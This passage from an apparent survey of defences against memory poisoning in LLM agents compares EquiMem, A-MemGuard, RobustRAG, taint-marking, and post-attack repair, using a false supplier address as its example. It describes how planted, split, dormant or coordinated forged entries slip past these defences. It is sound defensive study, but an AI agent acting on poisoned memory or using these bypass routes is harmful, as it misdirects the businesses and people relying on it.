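1. Count the stored entries that are close in meaning to the new one, *r*, and compare this with the average, *r̄*. For a single new entry, the detection score is about 1 − *r*/*r̄*. An entry with very many neighbours gets a low score because it could turn up in a wide range of searches.
2. Pick at random one query that each auditor was going to run anyway, and run it with and without the update. If *d*ᵢ is the difference between the two lists of results, from 0 to 1, and *w*ᵢ is the auditor's credibility, the alignment score is 1 minus the average of *w*ᵢ*d*ᵢ. Auditors lose credibility when their queries are invalid.
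3. Multiply the two scores and take the square root. An update with scores of 0.9 and 0.1 gets 0.3, whereas a simple average would give it 0.5.
4. Save the update if its score is at least the median of recently accepted ones, and keep the score as a weight that makes low-scoring entries less likely to appear in later searches.

For a memory that stores facts as a network, EquiMem checks whether a new link fits the links around it.

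In tests with six agents based on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, EquiMem did better than every other safeguard on all combinations of four task sets, three debate frameworks and four memories. Adversarial agents either planted false entries or coordinated their queries to raise the alignment score. With EquiMem, performance stayed within 2% to 5% of normal when one agent was adversarial and within 9% to 16% when three were. With three adversarial agents, teams protected by a model auditor or a perplexity filter lost 19% to 35% and often did worse than teams with no memory. EquiMem used no extra tokens and added less than 5% to the running time, while defences that call a model added 50% to 94%.

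These results are scores on whole tasks, so they don't measure how many false entries got into the memory. The formulas suggest that a narrow falsehood could get through, because EquiMem measures how widely an update would affect the memory, not whether the update is true. An entry with no close neighbours gets the best possible detection score, and a false address for one supplier won't change the results of queries about others.

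### Comparing entries at retrieval

Some entries look harmless until an agent applies them to a particular request. *A-MemGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "always prioritize urgent-looking emails", which sounds sensible but is harmful when the urgent-looking email is fraudulent. The paper cites a benchmark in which model-based detectors missed 66% of poisoned entries when examining each one individually.

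A-MemGuard instead has the model reason about the current request several times, each time with only one of the retrieved entries. It converts each line of reasoning into a chain of steps and discards entries whose chains differ too much from the others. It saves the rejected chains as "lessons" and compares the agent's final plan with them before the agent acts. Wei and colleagues report that this cut the success of direct attacks on a medical-records agent by over 97%, and of indirect attacks, in which an attacker tricks the agent into saving the corrupted entry, by over 60%.

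A-MemGuard assumes that only a small share of the memory is malicious, though Wei and colleagues give no exact limit. But it compares only the entries retrieved for a given request. If an agent retrieves five and three are planted, the planted ones can form the consensus even when the store holds thousands of honest entries. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (2026) reports that A-MemGuard fails in this way when an attacker floods the store with consistent forgeries. With a single retrieved entry there is nothing to compare, and the version tested in *MemForm* (2026) then skips the check. *When Agents Remember Too Much* adds that plain facts, such as an address, don't lead to lines of reasoning that can be compared. The extra reasoning also uses more tokens. In tests by Meng and colleagues, A-MemGuard used nearly twice as many as an unprotected memory.

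Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, present RobustRAG, a defence with a guarantee for systems that answer questions from retrieved passages. It divides the passages into small groups and has the model answer from each group separately, so a planted passage can corrupt only its own group's answer. In one version, the software counts how many of these answers contain each keyword, and the model writes a final answer from the most frequent keywords without seeing the passages again. If every passage forms its own group, one planted passage can add at most one to any keyword's count, whatever it contains.

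For some questions, RobustRAG's final answer is provably correct whatever the attacker writes, even if the attacker knows the method, the model and the question. The tests mainly used one malicious passage in ten. On a set of questions about current news, RobustRAG answered 71% correctly without an attack and guaranteed a correct answer under attack for 38%. An ordinary system answered 69% correctly without an attack and could guarantee none. Real attacks, which had succeeded over 90% of the time, succeeded about 10% of the time against RobustRAG. The tests used early models, such as Llama 2 7B and GPT-3.5.

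The tolerable share of malicious passages will not always be one in ten, because useful honest passages have to outnumber malicious ones and many retrieved passages may be irrelevant. If eight of ten notes are honest but only two of those eight give a supplier's return address, the two planted notes are enough to defeat the method. RobustRAG also needs a separate model call for each group of passages, and an agent using it has more difficulty combining facts from different notes. Keeping notes separate could, however, help against split attacks, whose fragments do harm only when combined.

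*MemShield* (Deshmukh and Das) looks for coordinated attacks in the entries' metadata instead of their content. This might reveal large numbers of forged entries that a consensus check would miss because they agree with each other.

### Limiting what an agent can do after reading

The last chance to stop a corrupted entry comes just before the agent acts. Zha and Wang's system assumes that untrusted text will sometimes get through, so it restricts the agent afterwards. When an agent reads an untrusted email, web page or message from another agent, the software marks its context as contaminated. The agent can still summarise, classify and analyse, but it can't send messages, run commands, change permissions or write to trusted memory without approval. The mark passes to everything the agent writes, and only a fresh context or an outside check can remove it.

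This works however convincing the text is, because the software never has to judge it. Zha and Wang prove that planted text that an agent reads back from a saved file can't trigger a high-risk action, if the software controls every such action and never loses a mark. They report that the complete system blocked all their test attacks on one agent framework without disrupting legitimate work, but they give no figures for the delay it adds or how many legitimate actions it stopped.

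In a business, that number could be large, because the buying agent reads suppliers' emails all day and would need approval for almost every message it sends. Zha and Wang try to reduce this burden by intervening at different points for different kinds of file. Agents can't change their core instructions. They can write ordinary working files, but can't read contaminated ones while they have their full powers. Memory entries wait for promotion. The authority labels described earlier could reduce the burden further by showing which actions an entry may support, so a person needs to approve only the rest.

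### Unusual truths, informed attackers and copies

Suppose a supplier really has moved its warehouse, and the memory contains five notes with the old address and one with the new address. A consistency check may reject the new note, and A-MemGuard and RobustRAG would favour the five old ones, so the returns agent would keep sending goods to the old address. Defences that compare entries need most entries to be current as well as genuine. AM-Sentry's retrieval screen would probably drop the new note too, since it excludes entries that contradict trusted information. A candidate memory handles this case best because it stores the new address but doesn't use it until someone confirms it by phoning the supplier on a number the retailer already had, not the one in the notice. This delays the update by perhaps a day.

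An attacker who knows the defence can usually get past a write filter by rewording the text, splitting it up or making it lie dormant. To get past A-MemGuard, they would plant several entries that agree with each other. RobustRAG's guarantee holds even when the attacker fully knows the defence, so they have to plant more passages than the guarantee covers. EquiMem did well against attackers who targeted its two scores, but those tests don't show whether it would stop a falsehood about a single supplier. Promotion rules and limits on actions don't depend on the attacker being unaware of them. The remaining weak point is the person who gives approval, who may believe a well-timed false notice as readily as an agent would.

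Poisoned content is even harder to deal with once agents have copied it. *MemLineage* (2026) points out that after an agent has put planted content into a genuine summary, only a record of where the content came from can reveal it. Copies also count as separate votes unless the software groups entries by source. If the address appears in a note, a summary and a list of frequent questions, one email has produced three of the ten passages that RobustRAG reads, which is more than its main tests allowed for. Zha and Wang's marks would follow the address into the summary, but only if they were in use when the buying agent first read the notice. The genealogy layer described earlier also wouldn't count the copies as confirmation.

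### Cleaning up after an attack

Once the retailer discovers that the address is false, it should first stop agents from retrieving the entry. Filtering entries after retrieval isn't enough. *Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (2026), which proposes a way to repair the memory of poisoned agents, compares its method with one such filter, a model that cleans retrieved entries before each use. This kind of filter leaves the store unchanged, so it has to catch the same entry every time. If it had a 90% chance of catching the entry each time, it would have about an 88% chance of missing it at least once in 20 retrievals.

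Sometimes the retailer knows only that an agent did something wrong, and has to work out which entry was responsible. Gao and colleagues' method is to run the same request again without one of the retrieved entries. If *r* is the original response and *r*₋ᵢ the response without entry *i*, then the influence of that entry is

Δᵢ = *d*(*r*, *r*₋ᵢ)

where *d* measures how different the two responses are. Removing the planted content turned 95.7% of the corrupted responses to direct attacks into correct ones, 88.9% for split attacks and 92.2% for dormant ones. The researchers knew which entries they had planted, though. A developer who doesn't would need ten extra runs to test ten entries individually and another 45 to test every pair. The new runs must also recreate the original situation, because a dormant entry has little influence in any other.

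The retailer then has to follow the links from the false entry to everything derived from it, as it would after revoking a source. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* describes Zep Agent Skills, a system that traces each part of a reusable procedure to the records of past runs that support it. If someone deletes one of those records, the system withdraws the procedure from search until someone repairs it. Quarantining entries like this also makes a false alarm easier to reverse than deleting them would.

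If no links exist, the retailer can restore a copy of the memory from before the notice arrived and re-add later entries from their original sources. This takes longer and may lose legitimate entries whose sources are gone. Agents that are still running need a fresh context, since they may have already loaded the false address.

The defence's own records may also need correcting. If A-MemGuard once rejected a supplier's genuine new address, it will have saved that reasoning as a lesson, which could later steer the agent away from the right address. Finally, the retailer has to find out which shipments went to the false address, and it can do that reliably only if its logs record which entries each action relied on.
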